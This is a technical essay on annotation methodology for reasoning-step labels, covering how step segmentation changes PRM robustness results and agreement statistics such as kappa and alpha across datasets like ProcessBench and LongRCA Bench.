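Zhang and colleagues tested how well PRMs perform when the step boundaries in ProcessBench change. Their model, BiPRM, scores each step twice, once with the steps in their normal order and once with them reversed, and combines the two scores. They compared it with an ordinary PRM that scores steps only in the normal order. They built both on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained them on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels with three training objectives.

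For the test, they merged some steps, split others and inserted noise. The table gives F1 scores before and after these changes, averaged here over the three objectives. F1 is ProcessBench's main score and combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them.

| Problems | Forward-only PRM, before | After | BiPRM, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school (GSM8K) | 43.8 | 39.7 | 48.2 | 44.6 |
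| MATH | 29.1 | 27.4 | 33.1 | 31.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 10.3 | 9.6 | 21.2 | 20.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 15.1 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| All four | 24.6 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 28.6 |

The evidence that BiPRM is more stable than the forward-only PRM is fairly weak. Zhang and colleagues report average drops of 5.24% for BiPRM and 7.52% for the forward-only PRM, and conclude that BiPRM is significantly more stable. But these percentages are relative to each model's starting score, and BiPRM started higher. In F1 points the drops are much closer, at 1.6 for BiPRM and 1.9 for the forward-only PRM. BiPRM also lost more points than the forward-only PRM in 4 of the 12 combinations of problem set and training objective, and more on average on OlympiadBench.

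Zhang and colleagues don't explain, in the main text or the appendices, how they updated the expert labels after changing the steps, so it is also unclear how much of either drop comes from the models. For example, if the first error is at index 3 and two earlier steps are merged, the error moves to index 2. A model that finds it will be marked wrong if the answer key still has 3. Splitting the step that contains the error is harder to handle, because the expert's label doesn't show which piece the error is in.

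Even if every label were correct, the number of steps would affect the score. If a PRM wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently, it accepts an error-free solution of 7 steps about 70% of the time. If the same solution is cut into 14 steps, the PRM accepts it only 49% of the time. Merging steps would raise the acceptance rate. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many steps they merged or split, or what noise they inserted. They give only one combined result for all three changes, so readers can't isolate the effect of step boundaries.

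The test measures how sensitive two PRMs are to changes in their input. ProcessBench's experts judged only the original steps, so the drops of 5.24% and 7.52% don't estimate how often people would change their labels. Measuring that would require similar groups of annotators to label the same solutions divided into steps in different ways, and to mark the exact clause they consider false. Researchers could then separate label changes caused by different judgements from those caused only by moving the step boundaries.

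## How segmentation changes an agreement figure when the judgements stay the same

Projects that label reasoning steps often have two or more people label the same solutions and then report how often they agreed. High agreement suggests that the annotators understood the instructions the same way. It doesn't show that their labels are right, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*).

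Segmentation also affects the agreement figure, even when no annotator changes their judgement of any clause. The worked examples that show this are invented rather than taken from a published study.

### Three measures of agreement

Exact-match agreement compares first-error indices. If two annotators label *M* solutions and give the same index on *m* of them,

exact-match agreement = *m*/*M*.

A solution that both consider free of errors counts as a match.

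Per-step percentage agreement compares the labels on every step. If there are *N* steps in total and the annotators give the same label to *a* of them,

*P*<sub>o</sub> = *a*/*N*.

Two people who labelled at random would also agree on some steps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>),

where *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If annotator A marks a share *w*<sub>A</sub> of the steps wrong and annotator B marks a share *w*<sub>B</sub> wrong, then

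*P*<sub>e</sub> = *w*<sub>A</sub>*w*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *w*<sub>A</sub>)(1 − *w*<sub>B</sub>).

Kappa is negative when agreement is lower than chance.

Artstein and Poesio argue for the correction because random labelling produces more agreement when there are fewer labels to choose from and when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each mark a random 5% of steps as wrong, they agree on average on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the steps. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance.

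### One disagreement in twelve clauses

Suppose a solution has 12 clauses. A places the first error in clause 5, which A considers an unjustified leap. B accepts clause 5 and places the first error in clause 6.

With one clause per step, they name different steps, so exact-match agreement on this solution is zero. If each annotator marks only the named step wrong, they agree on the other ten:

*P*<sub>o</sub> = 10/12 = 0.833

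*P*<sub>e</sub> = (1/12)(1/12) + (11/12)(11/12) = 122/144 = 0.847

κ = (0.833 − 0.847)/(1 − 0.847) = −0.09

Kappa is negative because two people who each picked a step at random would sometimes pick the same one, and A and B didn't.

Now suppose they follow the rule of Uesato and colleagues and mark every step from the error onward wrong. A marks eight steps and B marks seven, and their labels differ only on clause 5:

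*P*<sub>o</sub> = 11/12 = 0.917

*P*<sub>e</sub> = (8/12)(7/12) + (4/12)(5/12) = 76/144 = 0.528

κ = (0.917 − 0.528)/(1 − 0.528) = 0.82

Content analysis researchers generally treat a kappa above 0.8 as good reliability (Carletta, 1996, *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*). The same disagreement therefore gives a kappa that is worse than chance in one label format and good in the other.

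If labelling stops at the first error, only clauses 1 to 5 have labels from both annotators. They agree on four of the five, or 80%. B marked all five correct, so chance agreement is also 80% and kappa is 0.

Now join the clauses in pairs: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on. Both annotators' errors are in the third step, and they agree completely. If the pairing starts one clause later, the steps are 1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9, 10–11 and 12. A's error is now in the third step and B's in the fourth, so they disagree again. With only the named step marked wrong, the calculation for these seven steps is

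*P*<sub>o</sub> = 5/7 = 0.714, *P*<sub>e</sub> = (1/7)² + (6/7)² = 0.755, κ = −0.17.

With every step from the error onward marked wrong, A marks five steps and B marks four:

*P*<sub>o</sub> = 6/7 = 0.857, *P*<sub>e</sub> = (5/7)(4/7) + (2/7)(3/7) = 0.531, κ = 0.70.

| Cut | Steps | Same first-error index? | Only the named step wrong | Every step from the error onward wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
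| One clause per step | 12 | No | 83%, κ = −0.09 | 92%, κ = 0.82 |
| Pairs starting at clause 1 | 6 | Yes | 100%, κ = 1 | 100%, κ = 1 |
| Pairs starting at clause 2 | 7 | No | 71%, κ = −0.17 | 86%, κ = 0.70 |
| The whole solution | 1 | Yes | 100%, κ undefined | 100%, κ undefined |

In the last row, both annotators mark the only step wrong. Chance agreement is then also 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero.

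The two label formats also differ in whether agreement depends on how far apart the two named clauses are. If B had named clause 12 instead of clause 6, agreement under the one-clause cut would still be 83% and kappa −0.09 when only the named step is labelled wrong. When every later step is labelled wrong too, agreement would fall from 92% to 42% and kappa from 0.82 to 0.09. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) makes a similar criticism of kappa for topic boundaries marked in a text, where it corrects for chance but gives no credit for a near miss.

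The choice of chance-corrected measure matters much less here. Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but pools the two annotators' label frequencies, is 0.822 in the case where kappa is 0.824.

### How often two nearby marks share a step

The paired example depended on where the pairs started. To generalise it, suppose two marks are *d* clauses apart and every step is *k* clauses long. There are *k* possible starting positions for the boundaries. If *d* is smaller than *k*, then *d* of those positions put a boundary between the marks, and otherwise every position does. If all positions are equally likely, the marks share a step with probability

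max(0, 1 − *d*/*k*).

| Distance between the marks | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| *d* = 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

Two annotators who always chose neighbouring clauses would never choose the same step if each step were one clause, but would do so on seven solutions out of eight if each step contained eight clauses.

Real steps vary in length. If each gap between clauses independently has a 1/*k* chance of containing a boundary, steps average *k* clauses, and two marks *d* clauses apart fall in the same step with probability (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*d*</sup>. For marks one clause apart, this is the same as the probability for equal-length steps. For marks two clauses apart, it is 25%, 56% and 77% when steps average two, four and eight clauses.

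The assumption that boundaries fall at random is harder to defend, because real boundaries follow layout or meaning. Suppose one annotator tends to blame the phrase that sets up a calculation and another tends to blame the equation after it. All of these disagreements would appear in the step labels if the segmentation rule always cut between the phrase and the equation, and none would if it always kept them together. The formula averages over many kinds of disagreement and can be far off for any one kind.

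### Chance agreement and the share of wrong steps

Longer steps also make it easier to agree by luck, because there are fewer to choose from. If each annotator picks one of *n* steps at random, and all are equally likely, they pick the same one with probability

*n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*.

Chance agreement is one divided by the number of steps, which is 8% for 12 steps, 17% for 6 and 33% for 3. Artstein and Poesio derive the same formula for any set of equally likely labels. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) applies it to a task where annotators choose a location. They decided which word each word in a sentence depends on, and the paper set chance agreement at one divided by the average sentence length.

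Calculating chance agreement from the average number of steps understates it when solutions vary in length. If half the solutions have 4 steps and half have 16, the average is 10 steps, which suggests 10%. The actual chance of a match is the average of 1/4 and 1/16, or about 16%. For solutions with *n* steps, chance agreement is also higher than 1/*n* if errors are more common at some positions than at others.

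Step count affects agreement less when annotators declare some solutions error-free. Suppose each annotator independently declares half the solutions error-free and picks a step at random in the rest. They agree on 28.6% of solutions with 7 steps and 26.8% with 14. Most of these matches are on solutions that both declared error-free, and segmentation doesn't affect those.

Kappa on individual steps depends on the share of steps marked wrong. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of steps and each marks the same share wrong:

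| Steps marked wrong by each annotator | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |

Merging usually raises the share of wrong steps, so it can raise kappa even if percentage agreement stays the same. Once more than half the steps are wrong, further merging can lower kappa, because "wrong" is now the common label. Artstein and Poesio consider kappa's low values justified when one label is rare. Annotators who marked nearly every step correct without reading it would agree most of the time, so the useful test is whether they agree on the rare label.

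In one example, more disagreement goes with a higher chance-corrected score. Two people mark boundaries in a text of 50 utterances. When they divide it into broad segments, they disagree on two utterances, which gives 96% agreement and a chance-corrected score of 0.65. When they mark much smaller units, they disagree on six, which gives 88% agreement and a score of 0.75. The first score is lower because boundaries are rare with broad segments, so chance agreement is 89%, compared with 53% for the smaller units. The arithmetic would be the same if the labels were "wrong" and "correct" instead of "boundary" and "no boundary".

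Cutting up text that nobody disputes can raise the figures as well. Suppose every solution has *n* steps, each annotator marks exactly one of them wrong, and they choose the same step on a share *m* of the solutions. Pooling the steps of all the solutions gives

κ = (*mn* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

If two annotators match on half the solutions, percentage agreement is 75% with 4 steps, 92% with 12 and 98% with 50. Kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and then 0.49. Exact-match agreement would stay at 50% if all the extra boundaries were in passages that both annotators consider sound.

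### Why chance correction does not repair the comparison

Kappa is calculated from a table that counts how often the annotators gave each combination of labels. The table doesn't record how the text was divided into steps. If A objects to clause 5 and B to clause 6, and both clauses are in one step, that step is counted as one both marked wrong, just as it would be if they had objected to the same clause. Kappa's correction for chance agreement then adjusts for how common each label is among the steps, but it can't recover the disagreement over which clause was wrong.

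In the paper that recommends kappa to dialogue researchers, Carletta gives a related warning that researchers who compare values across studies need units chosen "sensibly and comparably". She asks readers to imagine one set of judgements about discourse boundaries, scored first over clause boundaries, then over word boundaries and then over the boundaries between single speech sounds. The judgements would be identical, but each finer base would add places where everyone agrees that there is no discourse boundary.

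Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017) measured this kind of effect in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, using full-body MRI scans of 84 children. Two radiologists had independently listed every lesion they saw. The researchers divided the body into 1, 9 or 95 regions and counted a region as positive for a radiologist who had reported any lesion in it. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

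| Regions per child | Regions in total | Disagreements | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 3 | 96.4% | 0.919 |
| 9 | 756 | 29 | 96.2% | 0.835 |
| 95 | 7,980 | 71 | 99.1% | 0.819 |

The radiologists' findings were the same in every row. With one region per child, the two radiologists could report entirely different lesions and still agree that the child had some. The finest division gave the highest percentage agreement but the lowest kappa, so the ranking of the divisions depends on the measure. The confidence intervals for the three kappas overlap, so the size of the effect in other patients is uncertain. Solutions also differ from scans, because a first-error index allows only one mark per solution, while a child can have many lesions.

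Carpentier and colleagues propose a version of kappa that doesn't need regions. It counts each radiologist's findings separately and divides the number that the other radiologist confirmed by the total, which gives 0.820 for these scans. If each annotator marked one wrong step per solution, this kappa would equal exact-match agreement. Extra boundaries in undisputed text would no longer raise it, but a boundary between clauses 5 and 6 would still turn a match into a miss.

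When the segmentation changes, chance-corrected agreement can move in opposite directions for two groups of annotators. Suppose each group has two members, who label 100 faulty solutions of 24 clauses each and choose the same clause on 60. In the first group, the members' choices are one clause apart on 20 solutions, two apart on 10 and at least eight apart on 10. In the second group, they are at least eight apart on all 40 remaining solutions. The table uses the shared-step formula for exact-match agreement, treats 1/*n* as chance agreement and ignores any short steps at the ends.

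| Clauses per step | Steps | Chance | First group, exact match | First group, corrected | Second group, exact match | Second group, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4% | 60% | 0.58 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 12 | 8% | 70% | 0.67 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 6 | 17% | 80% | 0.76 | 60% | 0.52 |
| 8 | 3 | 33% | 85% | 0.78 | 60% | 0.40 |

The two groups' corrected scores are indistinguishable with one clause per step, but with eight clauses per step, one group's score is nearly twice the other's. Working out the score at one step length from the score at another requires knowing how far apart the annotators' marks were.

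Kappa is still a reasonable measure within a project that gives everyone the same steps. Bakeman, Quera and Gnisci (2009), in *Observer Agreement for Timed-Event Sequential Data*, describe it as appropriate when pairs of observers receive the same separate units to code, such as turns in a conversation.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, describes two other measures for tasks in which annotators set the boundaries themselves. Gamma matches up the units that different people marked, combines their differences in position and label, and corrects for chance. Boundary Edit Distance counts the changes needed to turn one person's boundaries into another's, and takes near misses into account. Both become useful if annotators mark the faulty text directly, but neither would help if a project supplied the boundaries and kept only the step labels, because A and B would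 then have identical boundaries.

A weighted coefficient, which penalises distant disagreements more than close ones, would separate the two groups above. Artstein and Poesio favour such coefficients for many tasks but warn that their values are harder to interpret. The result also depends on whether distance is measured in clauses or steps, because clauses 5 and 6 are always one clause apart but can be in the same step or in adjacent steps.

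Agreement doesn't always depend on the units. *How unitizing affects annotation of cohesion* (2022) compared five ways of dividing material that raters scored for cohesion, three of them based on fixed intervals. Agreement was excellent under all five, with coefficients between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. These coefficients describe the reliability of scores averaged over several raters, which is usually higher than a single rater's. Moving a boundary slightly may also have little effect on a score for a general quality like cohesion, but it can move a false clause entirely from one step to another.

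### When longer steps lower agreement

Merging steps hides near misses, but it can also concentrate scattered disagreements in fewer steps. Suppose two annotators each wrongly flag 2% of sound clauses, independently. With one clause per step, they disagree on 3.9% of sound steps. With four sound clauses per step, each annotator flags 7.8% of steps, so they disagree on 14.3%. The number of disagreements barely changes, but there are only a quarter as many steps. Similarly, in the MRI study, the share of regions with a disagreement rose from 0.9% to 3.8% when the number of regions per child fell from 95 to 9.

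That still assumes that people judge each clause as they did before. But a longer step gives them more to check before they record a verdict, so they may overlook something or lose track of the argument.

Some evidence for this comes from machine translation. In *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality*, Elbayad, Ustaszewski and colleagues (2020) had professional translators mark errors in translations between English and German, with two annotators and 200 source segments for each direction. Kappa for agreement on the exact error type of each token (roughly, a word or punctuation mark) was 0.33 for translation into English and 0.40 for translation into German. They report that agreement dropped in longer segments, but not by how much, and speculate that longer segments are harder to annotate.

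Elbayad and colleagues measured agreement on tokens, so longer segments did not get the advantage that longer steps get from hiding near misses. The annotators also marked fewer mistranslations per token in longer segments, although total errors per token tended to rise with length. Elbayad and colleagues suggest that the higher mental load of longer segments may have made it harder to mark every error. They also suggest that mistranslated words may be easier to identify in short segments, which have fewer fluency problems.

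This is only indirect evidence about reasoning steps. The long and short segments were different sentences, so the long ones may have been harder for reasons other than length. Elbayad and colleagues also excluded the shortest and longest quarters of the available sentences, and the drop could be larger over a wider range. Someone who labels a solution usually reads all of it, however it is divided, so longer steps don't add to the total reading, but each verdict covers more claims.

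The two effects of longer steps on agreement could cancel out. In the first of the two groups above, moving from one clause per step to four raised exact-match agreement from 60% to 80% with no change in anyone's judgement. If the longer steps also caused one annotator to miss the error in a quarter of the solutions that would otherwise have matched, agreement would fall back to 60%. Someone who compared only the two agreement figures would conclude that segmentation made no difference, even though the annotators were missing more errors.

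## Reading and reporting agreement across datasets

An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large the steps were, how many annotators had to agree, and which solutions the project left out. Of the mathematical datasets discussed so far, ProcessBench comes closest to publishing all of this.

### ProcessBench and the discarded solutions

Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, who each named the first wrong step or declared the solution free of errors. If the three disagreed, a fourth expert labelled the solution, and then a fifth if necessary, until three had given the same answer. They discarded the solution if no answer had three votes after five experts, as in a 2–2–1 split. Overall, they discarded about 30% of solutions.

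The table gives the mean number of steps and the share of solutions on which the first three experts agreed. For solutions with an error, it also gives the share that needed a fourth or fifth expert to settle.

| Problems | Steps, with an error | First three agreed | Took a fourth | Took a fifth | Steps, error-free | First three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school (GSM8K) | 5.3 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 5.1 | 95.9% |
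| MATH | 6.8 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 6.0 | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 8.7 | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 7.4 | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. Weighting them by the number of solutions gives an overall agreement rate of about 66% among the first three experts (54% for solutions with an error and 88% for those without). Nearly all the discarded solutions lacked such agreement, so including them lowers the rate to about 46%. We can't make the same correction for each group of problems because the paper reports only an overall discard rate, but the harder groups probably lost more solutions.

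Agreement on faulty solutions falls by 19 percentage points from the grade-school problems to Omni-MATH, while the mean number of steps rises from 5.3 to 8.6. The extra choices directly explain little of this drop, because three people picking steps at random would all agree 3.6% of the time with 5.3 steps and 1.4% of the time with 8.6. More steps could also lead experts to choose different but nearby steps more often, but the problems also get harder, and experts have more to disagree about in harder problems.

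Two details in the table suggest that difficulty matters. Omni-MATH has slightly fewer steps per faulty solution than OlympiadBench but lower agreement. Agreement also falls on the error-free solutions, and near misses can't explain that drop because an expert who finds no error doesn't choose a step. Neither detail rules out an effect of step count. To separate the effects of difficulty and step count, we would need to measure agreement on the same solutions cut in different ways, or at least by step count within each group of problems.

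Knowing what the dissenting experts chose would also help. An expert who named the neighbouring step disagreed much less than one who found no error, but both count the same here. The sample record that Zheng and colleagues print shows only the final label, not the individual votes.

Agreement among three people is also a stricter test than the agreement between two that other projects report. If a fourth expert settled a case, two of the first three had agreed, so one of their three pairs matched. If it took a fifth, at most one pair matched. Pairwise agreement on faulty Omni-MATH solutions is therefore between 56% and 65%, compared with 47.8% for all three experts. These figures also exclude the discarded solutions.

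### Reviews that give no agreement figure

In the introduction to Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues write that the benchmark passed three rounds of "independent agreement checks". Their account of the process instead says that, after the initial annotation, three rounds of reviewers checked the labels for correctness and compliance with the guidelines. It gives no agreement rate.

Reviews like these can catch mistakes, but they don't measure how often two people working separately would choose the same label. A reviewer who sees that a colleague marked step 4 wrong may accept that label even if they would have chosen step 5 themselves. Measuring independent agreement would require a second annotator to label some of the solutions without seeing the first labels. Because Hard2Verify labels every step, the second set of labels would give both per-step agreement and exact-match agreement on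 the first error.

DeltaBench has a better basis for an independent agreement figure. He et al. divided the dataset among their own contractors and two suppliers, and deliberately gave some solutions to more than one group. They used the overlap to calculate an "annotation consistency rate" and required revisions when it was too low, but they report neither the rate nor the minimum they required. If they recalculated the rate after revisions, the later figure would be a poor measure of how well the annotators agreed at first.

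The overlap could also help answer the question about step size. DeltaBench's labels locate errors by both section and paragraph, so He and colleagues could calculate agreement at each level from the same judgements. The difference would show how much disagreement is missed when agreement is measured only by section.

### Root causes in long agent histories

When annotators disagree, the distance between the steps they chose shows whether larger steps would have made them agree. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) reports these distances for a task outside mathematics. It contains 1,140 records of AI agents failing at tasks such as repairing software or planning a trip. Each record has 156 steps on average, and each step is one recorded event, such as a message or a tool call. Annotators named the step that introduced the decisive error and the role responsible, such as the planner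 or the agent that books hotels. The decisive error is the earliest relevant error that the agents never repaired.

Two or three people labelled each of 294 records, which gives 310 pairs of labels. The two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and were within five steps of each other in 50.3%. The median gap was five steps.

The median gap of 5 steps in a record of 156 is low mainly because 40% of the pairs have a gap of zero, so it overstates how close the other pairs are. Among the 185 pairs that disagreed, only 31 were within five steps, and nearly two-thirds were more than 20 steps apart.

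Larger steps would remove only some of the disagreement. Joining the events into blocks of 20 would leave about eight steps in an average record. If gaps are spread evenly within the ranges that Zhang and colleagues report, exact agreement would then rise from 40% to about 53%. The 38% of pairs that are more than 20 events apart would still disagree.

Many of these pairs seem to disagree about what went wrong. The median gap between two annotators was 0 steps when they blamed the same role and 42 steps when they blamed different roles.

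Still, one of the paper's examples shows how step boundaries could create a disagreement. An agent planning a two-night stay treated nightly hotel prices as totals for both nights. It made this mistake for five properties in a single output, recorded as steps 73 to 77. The reference label is step 73, where the mistake first appears, but the property the agents eventually chose is in step 74. An annotator looking for the mistake that affected the final choice could reasonably name step 74. If the whole output were one step, both answers would be the same.

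Training may also affect agreement. In a calibration round on 100 other records, annotators chose the same step in 24.7% of pairs. Agreement was almost 16 points higher in the main round. The definition of the error had not changed, but the annotators had more practice at searching long records. Some of the main-round records may also have been easier.

### One set of marks, scored by sentence and by segment

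*SNAC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) gives a direct example of how the scoring unit changes agreement. Annotators worked through model-written summaries of books and films in segments of about three sentences, marking the words that made a summary incoherent, such as the name of a character who had not been introduced.

Goyal and colleagues then turned the marks into yes-or-no labels, once by sentence and once by segment. A unit counted as incoherent if it contained at least one coherence error. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

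α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>,

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Annotators | By sentence | By segment |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Both columns use the same marks, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring unit, which affects both near misses and chance agreement. All the annotators worked by segment, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have marked different words if they had worked sentence by sentence.

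Agreement on a fresh judgement of a larger unit can be quite different from agreement on small judgements added together. When Goyal and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the coherence of whole book summaries on a five-point scale, alpha was only 0.19. The rating scale may explain part of this. Converting the marks into one label per summary wouldn't have helped, because the summaries contained about 30 coherence errors each. Nearly all would have been labelled incoherent, with almost no variation from which to calculate alpha.

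Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, also collected separate judgements for two sizes of unit. Their annotators looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions, first in the whole answer and then in each section, with sections split at newlines. Alpha was 0.16 for whole answers and 0.15 for sections, so agreement was almost the same for both.

Annotators rarely reported errors, so percentage agreement on the sections looks much better than alpha. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but both reported an error in only 2% of comparisons. When at least one reported an error, both did just 13% of the time. Cecil and Freedman also found that annotators often missed errors that medical experts or fact-checkers later confirmed, so a section could contain errors even when annotators agreed it was sound.

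The next table collects the main figures. They come from different tasks, so a higher figure doesn't mean the annotators were more reliable. The first row repeats the result from Uesato and colleagues on solutions with a correct final answer.

| Project | Unit | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Whole solution | Same verdict | 87%, κ = 0.34 |
| ProcessBench, faulty solutions | Unit of reasoning | First three experts name the same first error | 48–67%, kept solutions only |
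| LongRCA Bench | Recorded event | Two annotators name the same root step | 40.3% |
| SNaC, experts | Sentence | Same yes-or-no label | α = 0.77 |
| SNaC, experts | Segment of about three sentences | Same yes-or-no label | α = 0.90 |
| Medical chatbot answers | Section between newlines | Same yes-or-no label | 85%, α = 0.15 |

### Making figures comparable

A project can make its agreement figures much easier to compare by doing the following:

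1. Fix the segmentation before labelling starts, and publish the divided text along with the rule.
2. Store the start and end of every step as character positions in the exact text that annotators saw.
3. Have annotators mark the faulty words as well as the step.
4. Keep every annotator's first label, from before any discussion or review.
5. Report the range of step counts, the label format and the number of discarded solutions for each group of problems.
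6. Score agreement on a unit that other projects can also use, as well as on the project's own steps.

The exact text matters because even small edits shift character positions. For example, when Zheng and colleagues reformatted solutions for ProcessBench, the markup around formulas changed, so character positions from the original text would no longer match the new version.

Once an annotator has found an error, marking the faulty words probably takes little extra time. If the error is an omission, the annotator could mark the unsupported claim and record that something is missing.

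Suppose two annotators label 200 solutions in this way, with these invented results:

| Result | Solutions | Agree by step | Agree by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finds an error | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Only one finds an error | 30 | No | No |
| Both mark overlapping words | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Both mark the same step but different words | 15 | Yes | No |
| Both find an error, in different steps | 15 | No | No |

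Exact-match agreement is 77.5% by step and 70% by words. The gap comes from the 15 solutions in the fourth row, which a finer segmentation could turn into disagreements. The full table separates disagreement about whether there is an error (30 solutions) from disagreement about its location. On the 90 solutions where both annotators found an error, they agreed on its location 83% of the time by step and 67% by words.

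Annotators rarely mark exactly the same characters, so the project has to decide how much overlap counts as agreement. One measure divides the number of characters both annotators marked by the number that at least one of them marked. In the solution about 200,000 and 20!, one annotator might mark only "200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴" and another the whole line, "200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴". They share 16 of 24 characters, an overlap of 67%, which counts as agreement if the threshold is one half.

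Differences in where annotators' marks begin and end can greatly lower measured agreement. Goyal and colleagues measured experts' word-by-word agreement on unexplained references to events or objects and found an alpha of 0.25, which rose to 0.39 after they extended overlapping marks to cover the same words. Telling annotators to mark the shortest complete claim might prevent some of these differences. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what a reader needs to know, which no rule about marking will resolve.

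Another option is to count two marks as agreeing if they are within a stated distance, as Zhang and colleagues do with five steps. The rate of chance agreement then depends heavily on the length of the record. Records in Who&When, an earlier dataset of agent failures, have a median of 10 steps, while those in LongRCA Bench have a median of 145. Two randomly chosen steps are within five of each other 80% of the time in a record of 10 steps, but only 7% in a record of 145. Measuring the distance in words would stop the result from changing when someone moves a boundary, but longer records would still have lower chance agreement. A project that uses a tolerance should therefore also report the chance rate.

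Projects can also use individual labels to check whether disagreement affects their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues compared six automatic methods for finding the root step. They repeated the comparison 10,000 times on the 294 records with more than one label, each time choosing one annotator's label at random for each record. The same method ranked first in every repetition at identifying the exact step, so that result holds despite the low agreement between annotators.

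### Alpha for freely marked text

Ordinary alpha needs a fixed list of units, which doesn't exist when annotators choose which words to mark. α<sub>U</sub>, a version for unitised text, treats the text as a continuous line on which each annotator places segments. Observed disagreement depends on how much text the annotators' segments cover differently, and expected disagreement is what random placement would produce. Two segments with slightly different ends therefore lower α<sub>U</sub> only a little.

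Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in the Automatic Analysis of Students' Diagnostic Reasoning*, used it on texts in which medical students and trainee teachers explained how they had reached a diagnosis. Annotators labeled stretches of text of any length with one of four activities, such as evaluating evidence or drawing a conclusion.

| What annotators had to agree on | Medicine | Teaching |
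|---|---|---|
| Segments, whatever their type | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Evaluating evidence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Generating evidence | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Generating a hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Drawing a conclusion | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Schulz and colleagues' annotators agreed well on where the segments were but less well on how to classify them. They often confused hypotheses with conclusions. When the researchers treated these two activities as one, α<sub>U</sub> rose to 0.71 for medicine and 0.62 for teaching. A single overall figure would not have separated disagreement about placement from disagreement about classification.

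The high agreement values for segments may not carry over to error marking. The medical texts averaged 64 tokens, with only about three outside any activity, so annotators marked almost all of the text and mainly had to decide where to divide it. In a reasoning trace, a faulty claim may be one line among dozens, and annotators mainly have to decide where it is. α<sub>U</sub> also gives no credit for marks that are close but don't overlap, so if one annotator marks clause 5 and another marks clause 6, they disagree completely, wherever the step boundaries are.

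The study also gives a reason for caution about ProcessBench's rule that three votes out of five are enough. For the medical texts, Schulz and colleagues required four votes out of five and had the annotators discuss the 517 cases that fell short. In 20% of those cases, the annotators chose a different label from the one a three-vote majority would have given. Their task differed from ProcessBench's, but more than a quarter of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench took five experts to reach three matching votes.

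### Giving the same solutions to annotators in three versions

The figures above cannot show whether different step boundaries would have changed annotators' judgements. An experiment could test this by dividing the same solutions at newlines, at sentence ends and at complete units of reasoning, then randomly assigning the versions to annotators with similar qualifications and training.

Each annotator would label a third of the solutions in each version and never see the same solution twice. At least two people would label every version of every solution. Annotators would see the whole solution in the same layout, with only the numbered step markers moved, because extra blank lines could affect how people read. One written rule would define an error, including how to treat corrections and skipped work. Annotators would mark the wrong step and the faulty words.

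Someone who doesn't know which version an annotator saw would then match each mark to a clause. This lets researchers calculate what the step label would have been under the other two segmentations if the annotator's judgement had stayed the same.

To test whether judgements did stay the same, the researchers can compare agreement within versions and between them. For one solution, let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the probability that an annotator who sees the first version names clause *c*, and let *q<sub>c</sub>* be the same probability for the second version. "No error" counts as one of the options. Let *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> be the chances that two annotators of the same version agree, and *B* the chance that two annotators of different versions agree. Then

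(*W*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub>)/2 − *B* = ½ Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (*p<sub>c</sub>* − *q<sub>c</sub>*)².

The right-hand side is zero only if annotators choose each clause as often in one version as in the other. Suppose 60% of annotators choose clause 5 and 40% choose clause 6 in both versions. Agreement is then 52% within each version and 52% between them. If 90% choose clause 5 and 10% choose clause 6 in the second version instead, agreement within versions averages 67%, while agreement between them is 58%. The 9-point difference is evidence that the segmentation changed annotators' judgements.

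| Pattern in the results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Annotators choose the same clauses in every version, and the step labels change as calculated | The boundaries changed the labels but not the judgements |
| Annotators choose different clauses depending on the version | The segmentation changed what people noticed or accepted |
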